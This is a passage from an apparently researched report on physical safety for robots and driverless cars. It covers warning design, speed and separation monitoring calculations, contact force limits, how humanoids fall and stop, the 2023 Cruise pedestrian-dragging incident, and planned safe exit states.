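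False alarms may not fully explain the result. Hazards were also less common in the second experiment, and the drivers were already locating about 93% of them, which left little room for a warning to help. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers kept responding to imperfect warnings, but those studies had eight or fewer false alarms in a session, while Song and Wolfe's drivers heard at least 20. People may stop responding after a certain number of false alarms, but nobody has established what that number is.

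### What happens on the road

Evidence from real driving is more encouraging. Song and Wolfe cite studies of police-reported crashes which found that forward collision warnings, which sound when a car is about to hit the one in front, reduced crash rates. Yet according to Kass, in *Unnecessary alarms*, about half of such alarms in everyday driving were unnecessary, and drivers responded to them little or not at all. The warnings seem to help even though drivers ignore many of them, but not in every situation. In the simulator study *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers' Visual and Driving Behaviors*, drivers braked later in near-collisions when they received a warning than when they did not, perhaps because they were already paying attention.

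An unnecessary alarm, unlike a false one, has a cause the driver can see. If a car ahead brakes and then turns off the road, the alarm was not needed but it made sense. People comply more readily with a system that gives unnecessary alarms than with one that gives false alarms, and they rate it more highly. A robot can apply this by stating the reason for its warning. "The basement light is off" is true and useful even to a woman who wasn't planning to go down, whereas "Danger!" would be wrong.

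A robot can also avoid sounding more certain than it is. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests that volcano alerts should describe a raised risk instead of seeming to predict an eruption, because people lose faith most when a yes-or-no prediction repeatedly fails. Missed eruptions also reduce trust. The failures to warn before the eruptions at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 drew lasting criticism, while the 1976–77 evacuation at La Soufrière in the Caribbean was later judged justified even though no eruption followed.

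Earlier warnings give people more time but are more often wrong. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* cites a study of 30 drivers in which warnings five to eight seconds before a collision improved safety most. Many situations that look risky eight seconds ahead end without a collision. Even a five-second warning would reach the woman in the hallway while she might still turn aside for her coat.

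### People whom a warning cannot protect

A warning only helps people who can hear it, understand it and react to it, and small children often cannot do all three. In *Children's response to a commercial back-up warning device* (2003), Sapien, Widman Roux and Fullerton-Gleason had 33 children aged three to five walk behind a parked car twice. The second time, the car was in reverse gear and its alarm was sounding. Eighteen children looked at the car or hesitated, but none moved out of the way.

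A person with dementia may fail at a different stage. If the woman has mistaken the basement door for the bathroom door, "The stairs are ahead" contradicts what she believes, and she may forget the sentence before acting on it. "The bathroom is on your left" might work better, because it helps her do what she already wants. The toilet light and the daughter's recorded voice in the smart flat worked this way.

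People who are deaf or hard of hearing may miss speech, and those with poor sight may miss a light. *What Does a Meow Mean?* (2026) describes a test of a home robot's signals in which one group of participants got the sounds without the display and another got the display without the sounds. This is an easy way to imitate blindness and deafness, but it does not replace testing with blind and deaf people, who have their own ways of following what goes on around them.

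*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) describes a museum robot that guides blind visitors and verbally asks people in its path to move. This usually worked, even on people who had their backs turned and would not have seen a light. However, some visitors did not understand the request, and the blind participants pointed out that many visitors came from abroad. They suggested letting the robot switch languages or adding a beep.

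### What a warning costs

A needless warning briefly distracts and annoys the person, and it may startle someone frail or lead the owner to switch the system off. A warning that directs attention to the wrong place can be worse than no warning. Song and Wolfe cite earlier work in which visual cues that pointed to the wrong spot made drivers much worse at locating the real hazard.

Even a correct warning leaves the person warned to avoid the danger. When the danger is the machine itself, this is often unfair as well as unreliable. A delivery robot that beeps at a man with a walking frame leaves him to get out of its way, even though it could slow down or go round him. Cohen and colleagues argue that robots in shared spaces should not rely on pedestrians to avoid them. Robot-safety standards rank warnings last because people may not follow them.

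Backup cameras shift the job of noticing danger from the child behind the car toward the driver, who can brake, so safety depends less on whether a three-year-old understands an alarm. HealthDay's *Backup cameras save kids lives study says* reports a 62% drop in backup accidents after the United States began requiring the cameras in new cars, in a study of children injured between 2011 and 2024. A before-and-after count cannot rule out other causes, and many older cars still have no camera.

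## Slowing down and keeping distance

A backup camera helps the driver brake in time, but a robot can brake by itself. In the usual method, called speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows and then stops as a person comes closer.

### Measure, compute, compare, slow

The control system repeats four steps many times a second:

1. It measures the distance between the person and the nearest moving part of the robot.
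2. It computes the distance the robot needs in order to stop before contact if the person keeps walking toward it.
3. It subtracts the distance needed from the distance measured. The remainder is the clearance.
4. If the clearance runs out, it slows the robot. If slowing is not enough, it triggers a protective stop and keeps the robot at a monitored standstill.

Slowing helps because a slower robot needs less room to stop, so the distance needed shrinks the next time the system computes it.

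The sensors are usually outside the robot, as Marvel and Norcross (2016) describe in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*. A simple version uses a laser scanner with two zones. In the factory cells of *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot slows linearly as a worker approaches, from full speed at the edge of the outer zone to a stop at the edge of the inner one. If the inner zone ended at one metre and the outer at two, the robot would run at half speed when a worker stood at 1.5 metres.

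### How much distance the robot needs

The formula for the distance needed comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people. ISO (2025) moved most of its requirements into the second part of ISO 10218. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the documents chapter by chapter and found the distance formulas in a new annex, which is now a binding part of the standard. The formula adds six distances:

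S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table explains them and gives two worked examples. In both, a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 metres a second and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react. The faster robot then needs 0.3 seconds to brake to a stop, and the slower one needs 0.1 seconds.

| Term | Meaning | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the robot is at rest | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m |
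| S_r | How far the robot travels before it begins to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 m |
| S_s | How far it travels while braking | 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0125 m |
| C | Reach allowance: how far a hand or body can get past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Uncertainty about the position of the person and of the robot | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
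| S_p | Distance needed | 1.19 m | about 0.66 m |

The braking distance contains a factor of one half because a robot that brakes steadily moves at half its starting speed on average. More than half of the 1.19 metres comes from the person's walking, so quick reactions and good brakes shorten the distance both by reducing how far the robot travels and by giving the person less time to come closer. Slowing the robot to a quarter of its speed cuts the distance by less than half, because the allowances stay the same.

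The reach allowance depends on the sensor. For a light curtain, it is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the thickness in millimetres of the thinnest object that the curtain reliably detects. If d is 39, the allowance is 200 millimetres, as in the example.

Published calculations give similar distances, with one exception. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculates 1.17 metres for one robot arm, including 0.85 metres for the distance the person walks. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates only 0.236 metres for an arm moving at five metres a second, which seems too little. The calculation assumes that the arm stops in a tenth of a second and within 50 millimetres, but an arm braking steadily from that speed would travel 250 millimetres in that time. It also leaves out the uncertainty in the robot's own position. Correcting both gives a distance of nearly half a metre.

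If the sensors cannot measure the person's speed, the formula uses 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walk. That suits the working adults ISO 10218 is written for. The old woman in the hallway walks at half that speed, so the faster robot would need a distance of only 0.87 metres from her. It would need 1.75 metres from a grandchild running at three metres a second, so a home robot set up for a brisk walk would stop too late for the child.

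### Why poor sensing makes a robot slow

Suppose a cheaper camera adds 0.3 metres to the uncertainty. The robot moving at 1.0 metre a second now needs 1.49 metres, so it has to begin slowing 30 centimetres earlier. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves the formula for the robot's speed, which gives the fastest speed allowed at a measured distance S:

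v_max = √(v_h² + (a × T_r)² + 2a × (S − F)) − a × T_r − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, T_r the reaction time, a the rate at which the robot brakes, and F the sum of the reach allowance and the uncertainties. For a robot that brakes from 1.0 metre a second in 0.3 seconds, the limits are:

| Distance to the person | Speed allowed with 0.1 m of uncertainty | Speed allowed with 0.4 m of uncertainty |
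|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.8 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.3 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.78 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.52 m/s | 0.07 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.23 m/s | 0 (stopped) |

An extra 0.3 metres is a realistic error. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) compared estimates of a person's position from a depth camera and image-recognition software with measurements from a precise motion-capture system. Up to four metres from the camera, the software that located individual body parts estimated their depth to within about 15 centimetres. Beyond five metres, the errors could exceed half a metre.

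Brakes and reaction times also get worse with use. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose reaction has slowed by 0.06 seconds, whose brakes have weakened and whose position uncertainty has grown by 0.1 metres. The robot needs 0.956 metres more distance than before, about 2.86 metres in total. The weaker brakes account for 0.70 metres of the increase, the slower reaction for 0.156 and the position uncertainty for 0.10. A robot still using its original figures would come much too close. A walking humanoid's stopping time varies even when the robot is new, because it depends on the robot's balance and its point in the stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore uses the longest stop measured.

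### Allowing contact but limiting its force

A robot that has to hand someone a tool cannot keep a metre away. It can instead use power and force limiting, which lets it touch people but not hit or squeeze them too hard. Designers round off its edges, pad its surfaces and limit its speed. In a simple model, the peak force of a blow is proportional to the robot's speed.

Force and pressure limits depend on the kind of contact. They are lower when the robot pins a hand against a table than when it knocks an arm aside, because the pinned hand cannot escape. According to IBF Solutions, pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged parts and force limits for broad or padded ones.

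Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, measured when such contact begins to hurt. They tested 112 volunteers at 28 points on the body. For pinching, an operator turned a crank that pressed a small foam pad or a metal block against the volunteer at one millimetre a second, until the volunteer felt slight pain and released it with a switch. For impacts, a weighted pendulum struck the same spot a little faster each time until the volunteer reported pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they would not tense up before a blow. These are some of the limits that the researchers proposed for blunt contact:

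| Body part | Pinched | Struck |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 40 N | 70 N |
| Temple | 60 N | 90 N |
| Abdomen | 60 N | 90 N |
| Breastbone | 80 N | 110 N |
| Shin | 150 N | 260 N |
| Palm | 150 N | 330 N |

Sixty newtons is about the weight of six litres of water. Each limit is the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, weighted for a workforce that is 70% male, so about three people in four would feel slight pain at the limit. But bruising or swelling seems to need about three times the force that causes the first pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a study of 40 men, found a similar gap between first pain and unbearable pain. Pain began at 24 to 107 newtons on average, depending on the body part, and became unbearable at 90 to 430.

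The official limits rest on weaker evidence. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page by the German accident insurers, some came from a search of the medical literature and others from a pain study at the University of Mainz. Behrens and colleagues point out that the Mainz study covered only pinching by a small, fairly sharp object, and that the limits for blunt contact were estimates. Hartmann and colleagues found the same values in the 2025 edition of the standard, in an annex for guidance only, although the standard now requires measuring contact force and pressure. DIN's *Collaborative safety* lists an international project on new thresholds that began in June 2025.

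Behrens and colleagues tested healthy volunteers aged 16 to 67, and doctors ruled out any test on the neck muscle as too dangerous. The results are therefore of little use for judging the risk to a frail woman of 85. The bigger danger to her may be that a push too gentle to hurt knocks her over.

### When a person may be hidden

Sensors cannot measure the distance to someone behind a cabinet or around a corner. A cautious designer therefore assumes that a person is about to walk out from the nearest hidden point, and uses the distance to that point in the formula. With good sensing, a home robot is then allowed to travel at up to 0.52 metres a second when it passes an open doorway 0.8 metres away, but only 0.23 metres a second when the doorway is 0.6 metres away. The robot slows at every doorway, although there is rarely anyone there.

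In *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012) adapted a tracking system with several laser scanners to monitor the distance between people and a robot, and added a check for places where something blocks the scanners' view. A robot with a map of these places has to slow down only near them.

On a road the worst case costs much more. Suppose that a driverless car passes a parked van, leaving 1.5 metres between the van and its own path, and that a child walks out from in front of the van at 1.5 metres a second. The child needs one second to reach the car's path. The car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. (All these figures are invented.) If the child appears far ahead, the car can stop. If the child appears very close, the front of the car has gone by before the child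 reaches its path, although the child could still run into its side. The car is safe at every distance in between only if it needs no more room to stop than it covers in that one second at constant speed:

v × 0.5 + v² ÷ (2 × 7) ≤ v × 1.0, so v ≤ 7 m/s

That is about 25 kilometres an hour. A kilometre of parked vans takes 143 seconds at that speed, compared with 72 seconds at 50.

If the child runs at three metres a second, he reaches the car's path in half a second. The car's reaction uses up that time, so no speed is safe. Moving over helps as much as slowing down. With three metres between the van and the car's path, the car can safely drive at 25 kilometres an hour even if the child runs. Where the road is too narrow for that, the designer has to decide how fast the hidden child could plausibly run, and accept that a few children will be faster.

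### What the distance costs

The standard formula treats a worker standing still at a bench one metre away as if she were walking into the robot. In the example above, it limits the robot to 0.78 metres a second for as long as she stays there. If the system could rely on her standing still, the limit would be about 1.85 metres a second. Most of these slowdowns are false alarms. Unlike a beep, they take up little of the worker's attention, but they delay production.

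One remedy is to move the protective zones. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, a camera records where people stand over time, and software proposes a new layout and compares it with the old one on cost, cycle time and use of space.

Another approach is to combine distance monitoring with force limits. Bricher and Müller's robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs on it. The robot moved at up to 1.6 metres a second when he was far away. When he came close, it kept moving, but slowly enough that contact would be tolerable. With the best recognition software, the cycle was more than 15% shorter than with a laser scanner, and up to 35% shorter than at a constant slow speed. The test involved one worker, one task and ten repetitions per method, and the system is not certified. One of the four recognition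 methods completely failed to detect a person in certain poses, which is far more serious than a slow cycle.

The largest gains so far come from predicting the person's movement. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm moving parts for just over four hours near a person whose movements they had recorded. Under the standard formula, the arm completed 41 laps and averaged 15% of its planned speed. Their own two controllers also use the person's acceleration, so the arm does not have to stop for someone who is already slowing down. Both also let the arm swerve. One completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of its target points and swung into the worker's space. The other kept the arm close to its path, completing 789 laps and reaching 93% of the points.

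A factory whose robot managed only 41 laps in four hours would probably rearrange the work, so the comparison overstates the advantage of the new controllers. The researchers also tested the second controller on a real arm with live tracking of a person. The arm sometimes kept moving toward the person when the predicted gap was already below the minimum, because it could not reverse quickly enough. They suggest a larger fixed allowance, which would lose some of the gained speed.

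## Stopping, and when a stop is dangerous

When slowing down does not leave enough distance, a robot stops. Factories adopted stopping as their standard response to danger because most of their robots are arms on a fixed base. An arm needs electricity to move, and in most designs springs clamp its brakes shut when the power fails, so an arm without power usually stays where it is and hurts nobody. A worker can then restart the robot, so a false alarm does little harm.

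Stopping can be dangerous if the machine needs power to stay put, if something may run into it, or if it is holding someone. A walking robot that loses power falls over. If a car stops in traffic, the driver behind may hit it. An arm that stops while pressing a hand against a table goes on pressing.

### Robots that need power to stand

A chair is statically stable because its centre of mass lies above the area between its legs, so it stands without any control. A walking person is dynamically stable, because she keeps tipping toward her next step and stays upright only by constantly correcting her balance. Two-legged robots walk in the same way, with software making the corrections. The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, uses the term "actively controlled stability" for any robot that needs active control to stay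 balanced and could become unstable without power. That includes four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels.

A falling humanoid robot is a serious hazard. Suppose an 80-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.8 metres above the floor loses power while leaning five degrees. If it topples like a stiff pole, it hits the floor about a second later with 80 × 9.8 × 0.8, or roughly 630 joules, of energy. The 150-kilogram home robot in ISO's worked example has 75 joules of kinetic energy at full speed. Some humanoids weigh close to 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, an Indian newspaper, in mid-2026. Their makers knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, but the machines have only begun to enter workplaces.

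Cutting the power to a walking humanoid can make it fall, which can be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, by the technology chief of FORT Robotics, uses this point to argue for milder responses such as slowing, rerouting or pausing. FORT sells safety controllers, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but the physics is not in dispute.

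Nor can a walking robot simply freeze. To come to rest, it has to put a foot roughly this far ahead of its centre of mass:

distance = v × √(h ÷ g)

Here v is the robot's speed, h the height of its centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. At one metre a second, with the centre of mass at 0.8 metres, the distance is 0.29 metres. If the stop signal arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step before it can stand still. At half the speed the distance is 0.14 metres, and a foot already on the ground may reach that far. Slowing down early therefore makes a later stop both shorter and easier.

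Siemens engineers measured such stops for *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. A Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, carried cubes around a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, and the worst case was about 1.1 seconds with sensor and radio delays included. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.76 metres in that time, compared with 0.64 metres in the 0.4 seconds needed by the arm in the earlier example. The humanoid can also walk toward the curtain, which adds to the distance it needs.

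The engineers also broke the link between the safety controller and the robot in four different ways, three times each. Every time, the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but twelve trials can't rule out occasional falls, since a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would get through all twelve 28% of the time.

An abrupt halt can knock the robot off balance, so stopping harder does not always make it safer. The robot must also keep balancing after it stops, so it stays safe only as long as its software and motors keep working. For comparison, the engineers cite a Siemens design for ordinary machines in which two relays cut the power. The relays fail dangerously about 1.45 times per billion hours, or once in 79,000 years of continuous running. Nobody has established a failure rate for the G1's balancing software, so the engineers could use the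 usual methods to assess the light curtain and the safety controller, but not the stop itself.

### Knowing in advance whether a stop will work

One way to reduce this problem is to check continuously whether the robot could still stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, start from a fixed stopping movement that ends with both feet on the ground and the arms raised beside the body. They then train a neural network to estimate the chance that this movement will succeed from the robot's present position:

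1. They record the robot doing its normal task and pick out moments from the recording.
2. From each moment, they simulate the stopping movement. It succeeds if the robot reaches the final posture in time without falling, hitting something it should not, or bending a joint too far.
3. They train the network on these successes and failures.
4. They find where the network's estimates are worst, simulate more moments of that kind and train it again.

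The fourth step matters because a machine can easily stop at almost any moment in a normal task, so random sampling yields few of the failures the network has to recognise.

While the robot works, the monitor triggers a stop whenever the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold. The robot may therefore stop when nobody is near it, because a few steps later it might no longer be able to. A higher threshold misses fewer dangers but causes more false alarms. The team has run the monitor on a real G1, but it covers one known task in one known place, and a network's estimate does not provide the guarantee that safety certification requires. A monitor for a home would be harder to build because the furniture moves and the task changes from hour to hour.

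### Kneeling, collapsing and wheels

Makers of humanoid robots have so far handled the problem in different ways. Agility Robotics, an American company, gave an earlier version of its warehouse robot Digit an emergency stop that keeps the motors powered until the robot can halt without falling, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes. This is a category 1 stop, and those robots still had to work behind barriers.

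On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled the Digit 5, a robot it designed to work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot detects people nearby, can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, and gives light and sound signals before it moves. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a company video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The robot can also step out of the way or stand still, and Agility's technology chief said the choice depends on what kind of human presence it detects.

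Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass and puts more of its body on the floor, so it is less likely to topple if the power then fails and has less far to fall. But kneeling takes time. If it took two seconds (an invented figure), a person walking at 1.6 metres a second would cover 3.2 metres before the robot finished. The robot would have to detect her from farther away than that, which is difficult when she comes round a corner. It also has to stand up again before it can go back to work, so a false alarm delays it longer than it would a robot arm. According to Claims Journal, even with these measures, humanoids with legs are less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

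David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, the company's 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, folds down onto itself. A rigid robot 1.8 metres tall can hit anyone within 1.8 metres as it topples, whereas one that folds up mainly endangers people right beside it. It can still land on a child's foot, and whatever it was carrying falls too. Reger was describing the intended behaviour, which is weaker evidence than a test in which the joint fails.

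Other companies avoid the problem by building robots without legs. Dexmate, a Californian firm, puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low, though wheeled robots cannot climb stairs. Brandt, in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, also favours simpler machines, but he has a commercial interest as technology chief of Universal Robots, which makes robot arms. He notes that the reliability of a whole system is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. If each of 30 joints gets through a shift without failing 99.9% of the time, all 30 do so only 97% of the time. That overstates the risk of falling, since a robot can lose a finger joint and stay upright, but it can't lose many joints in its legs.

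### The ISO 25785-1 project

No published ISO standard yet covers industrial robots that balance. According to the proposal for a new standard, posted on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of robots that move around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility helped propose the new standard.

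Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. The experts found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, because robots differ in how many arms, legs and wheels they have, so they grouped together the robots that may fall when the power goes off. Franklin expects the standard around May 2028, which she called fast for standards work. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, and a second part, on complete installations, was still to come.

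The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it doesn't cover a humanoid in the old woman's hallway. ISO refers makers of such robots to other standards, including ISO 13482. Agility's chief business officer told Bloomberg that humanoids will reach the home by way of industry. If he is right, household humanoids will arrive after several years of experience with robots falling in warehouses, where the people nearby are working adults who can step aside.

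### The minimal risk condition

A car stays upright without power, but stopping can be dangerous because of the traffic around it. SAE International, the engineering society that defined the widely used levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The car can stop in its lane, pull over or, if it is still able to, drive back to its depot. At the lower levels of automation a human driver may have to bring the car to this state, but a driverless car must reach it by itself.

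A "minimal risk condition" is minimal only in comparison with the car's other options at that moment. Stopping in the lane of a dark motorway may be the least bad choice after a sensor fails, but it is still dangerous, and pulling over requires the car to keep driving with the fault. Stopping can also harm people outside the car, as when driverless taxis blocked streets during a San Francisco blackout, or passengers who cannot get out. A car on a level crossing has to clear the rails before it does anything else.

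On 2 October 2023, one of these choices badly injured a pedestrian in San Francisco, though she survived. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement between the American road-safety agency and the robotaxi company Cruise, a human driver hit her in the lane next to a driverless Cruise car and fled. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) before its final stop.

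Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved. After a collision, the software's collision detection subsystem either had the car pull over out of traffic, as it did in many cases, or kept it where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software classified this frontal impact as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over.

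Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the crash, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Carrier Management (2024) reports that after the crash the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her and was wrong about its own position. A human driver who had just seen someone disappear in front of the bonnet would probably have got out to look.

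Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. The fault was in 950 of its driving systems. If each drove 40,000 miles a year, the fleet would have one such collision every three months to two and a half years. Cruise changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. Cruise had shown NHTSA the video, but its first two written reports to the agency left out the dragging, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

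After a collision, a car should not move until it has accounted for everyone it was tracking just before. A car that halts after every bump will block a lane, usually with nobody underneath it, but the lane clears once someone moves the car, while an injury may be permanent. This car had tracked the woman accurately until the impact, so her disappearance from its tracking was reason enough to stay put.

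### Braking for nothing

A car can also harm people by stopping when it had no need to. Suppose it is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and another car is following 15 metres behind. Its software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. She travels nearly 21 metres before her brakes come on, and hits the stopped car at about 32 kilometres an hour. (The figures are invented but ordinary.)

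If the first car had braked at 3 metres per second squared, the driver behind would have stopped in time. When a car is unsure whether there is an obstacle, gentle braking gives it time to look again and gives the driver behind time to react. But gentle braking also lengthens the car's stopping distance from about 14 metres to 32, which is dangerous if the obstacle turns out to be a child.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) describes the same problem of unexpected braking when a vehicle or cyclist came up quickly from behind. The software sometimes mispredicted the follower's path, the sensors were less precise at close range, and at times the car reacted to a supposed danger ahead that was unrelated to the follower. NHTSA had opened an investigation in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions, all with a safety driver on board. Cruise argued that its cars braked unexpectedly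 far less often than human drivers do, and that updates had already reduced the problem. NHTSA still asked for a recall, which covered 1,194 cars.

Regulators test for false braking by driving a car at things that look like obstacles. The American rule on automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA issued in 2024, has two such tests, both at 80 kilometres an hour. In one, the car drives over a steel roadworks plate, which can look like an obstacle to radar. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. The system may not add more than a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, about 2.5 metres per second squared, to any braking by the driver. On the figures above, the driver behind could cope with that. The UN's rule for lorries and buses has a similar test with parked cars.

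These tests detect a system that brakes for steel plates and parked cars, but they cannot measure how often a car will brake for steam, a billboard or a plastic bag in a million miles of driving. They also do not put a fast-approaching vehicle behind the car, which was the situation in the Cruise recall.

### Rules on fallback manoeuvres

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on certain roads while the driver stays ready to take over. If the driver ignores the request to take over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally after ten seconds. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, the driver in the example above would stop with a few metres to spare.

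*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted the first worldwide regulation for driverless cars on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) adds that they need an audited safety management system, credible tests and continued monitoring of cars on the road. The regulation, number 185, is not yet in force. According to the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless there are enough objections within six months of his notice, so late January 2027 at the earliest.

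In May 2026 the drafters also replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one annex, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. "Mitigated" is a weaker claim than "minimal", and it fits the Cruise case better, since a car that stops after a crash may have reduced one risk while a person is still trapped underneath it.

The US federal government has acted mainly after the fact. In the Cruise cases, NHTSA relied on mandatory crash reports, recalls and a fine. Several states, including Arizona and Texas, require a driverless vehicle to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails. That requirement would not have prevented the dragging, because the driving system had not failed in that sense. The car could still drive, and it pulled over because its software classed that as the safest response.

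### Arms that keep holding on

Stopping can be dangerous even for fixed arms, the machines for which engineers devised the stop. If an arm presses a worker's hand against a table, detects the contact and stops, its brakes lock with the hand still underneath. The arm keeps pressing on the hand, and the worker cannot pull free.

ISO/TS 15066 models the hand as a spring that pushes back with 75 newtons for each millimetre a robot arm squeezes it. Two millimetres of squeezing produce 150 newtons, the limit that Behrens and colleagues proposed for a pinched palm. Even at 20 millimetres a second, an arm that takes a tenth of a second to react travels those two millimetres before it starts to brake. At the reduced speed of 250 millimetres a second it travels 25 millimetres, which would crush the hand unless the arm itself gave way. No stop is quick enough at ordinary speeds, so designers try to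 leave gaps too wide to trap a hand.

If a hand gets trapped, the arm has to move. On the same spring model, backing off two millimetres removes the force. ISO 10218 therefore requires that people can move a robot's axes without drive power in an emergency, if practicable by one person. The general standard, ISO 12100, also mentions parts that people can move by hand after an emergency stop, ways to reverse a movement, and means for trapped people to call for help. Releasing the brakes can also be dangerous, because an arm above the hand may sink under its own weight, and ISO 10218 requires the instructions to warn of this.

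These measures depend on somebody else being nearby. In a factory, a colleague can run over and release the brakes. If a home robot traps the old woman's wrist against a kitchen counter, she may be alone and unable to reach the release, and the robot will stay stopped until someone resets it. A home robot should therefore be able to let go by itself. The safest way to do this is usually to move the arm back along the path it took, since that space was empty a moment ago. The Cruise car instead moved forward, over ground its sensors could not see.

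### Planning the way out

A designer who wants a machine to stop safely has to decide beforehand what it should do in each situation. The safe response may be a movement, such as finishing a step, kneeling, clearing the rails or releasing a grip. Process engineers have long designed valves this way. If a chemical plant loses power, a spring closes the fuel valve, while the cooling water valve opens. Either valve could cause an accident if it were in the opposite position.

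Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, applies the idea to industrial robots that lose permission to act, for instance when a supervising system withdraws it mid-task. He points out that stopping a physical action halfway can create a new risk. He wants approved exit states that the machine can move to from whatever state it is in. Standards for batch processes and packaging machines (ISA-88 and PackML) already define some exits, such as an orderly hold or an abort, but he advises engineers to check whether they cover every case.

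A hypothetical home robot that helps a woman out of her armchair shows why a machine needs more than one way to break off a task.

| Moment | If the robot simply froze | Planned exit |
|---|---|---|
| Its arms are moving toward her | Nothing happens to her | Stop, then draw the arms back |
| It has gripped her, and she is still seated | It has trapped her in the chair | Loosen its grip and withdraw |
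| She is halfway up | She hangs from its arms and tires | Lower her slowly onto the seat |
| She is standing and leaning on its arm | It can serve as a handrail for a while | Stay still, call for help, and let go once she holds something else |

Gill-Lakhowal separates withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard, and the table needs the same distinction. If the robot has only lost its permission, its motors still work and it can lower the woman gently. If a motor has failed, the robot may be unable to do this, and the designer needs to provide another exit, such as a brake that lets the arm sink slowly. The supervising system must also leave the robot enough authority to finish the exit, or a command meant to make the robot safe would leave her suspended.

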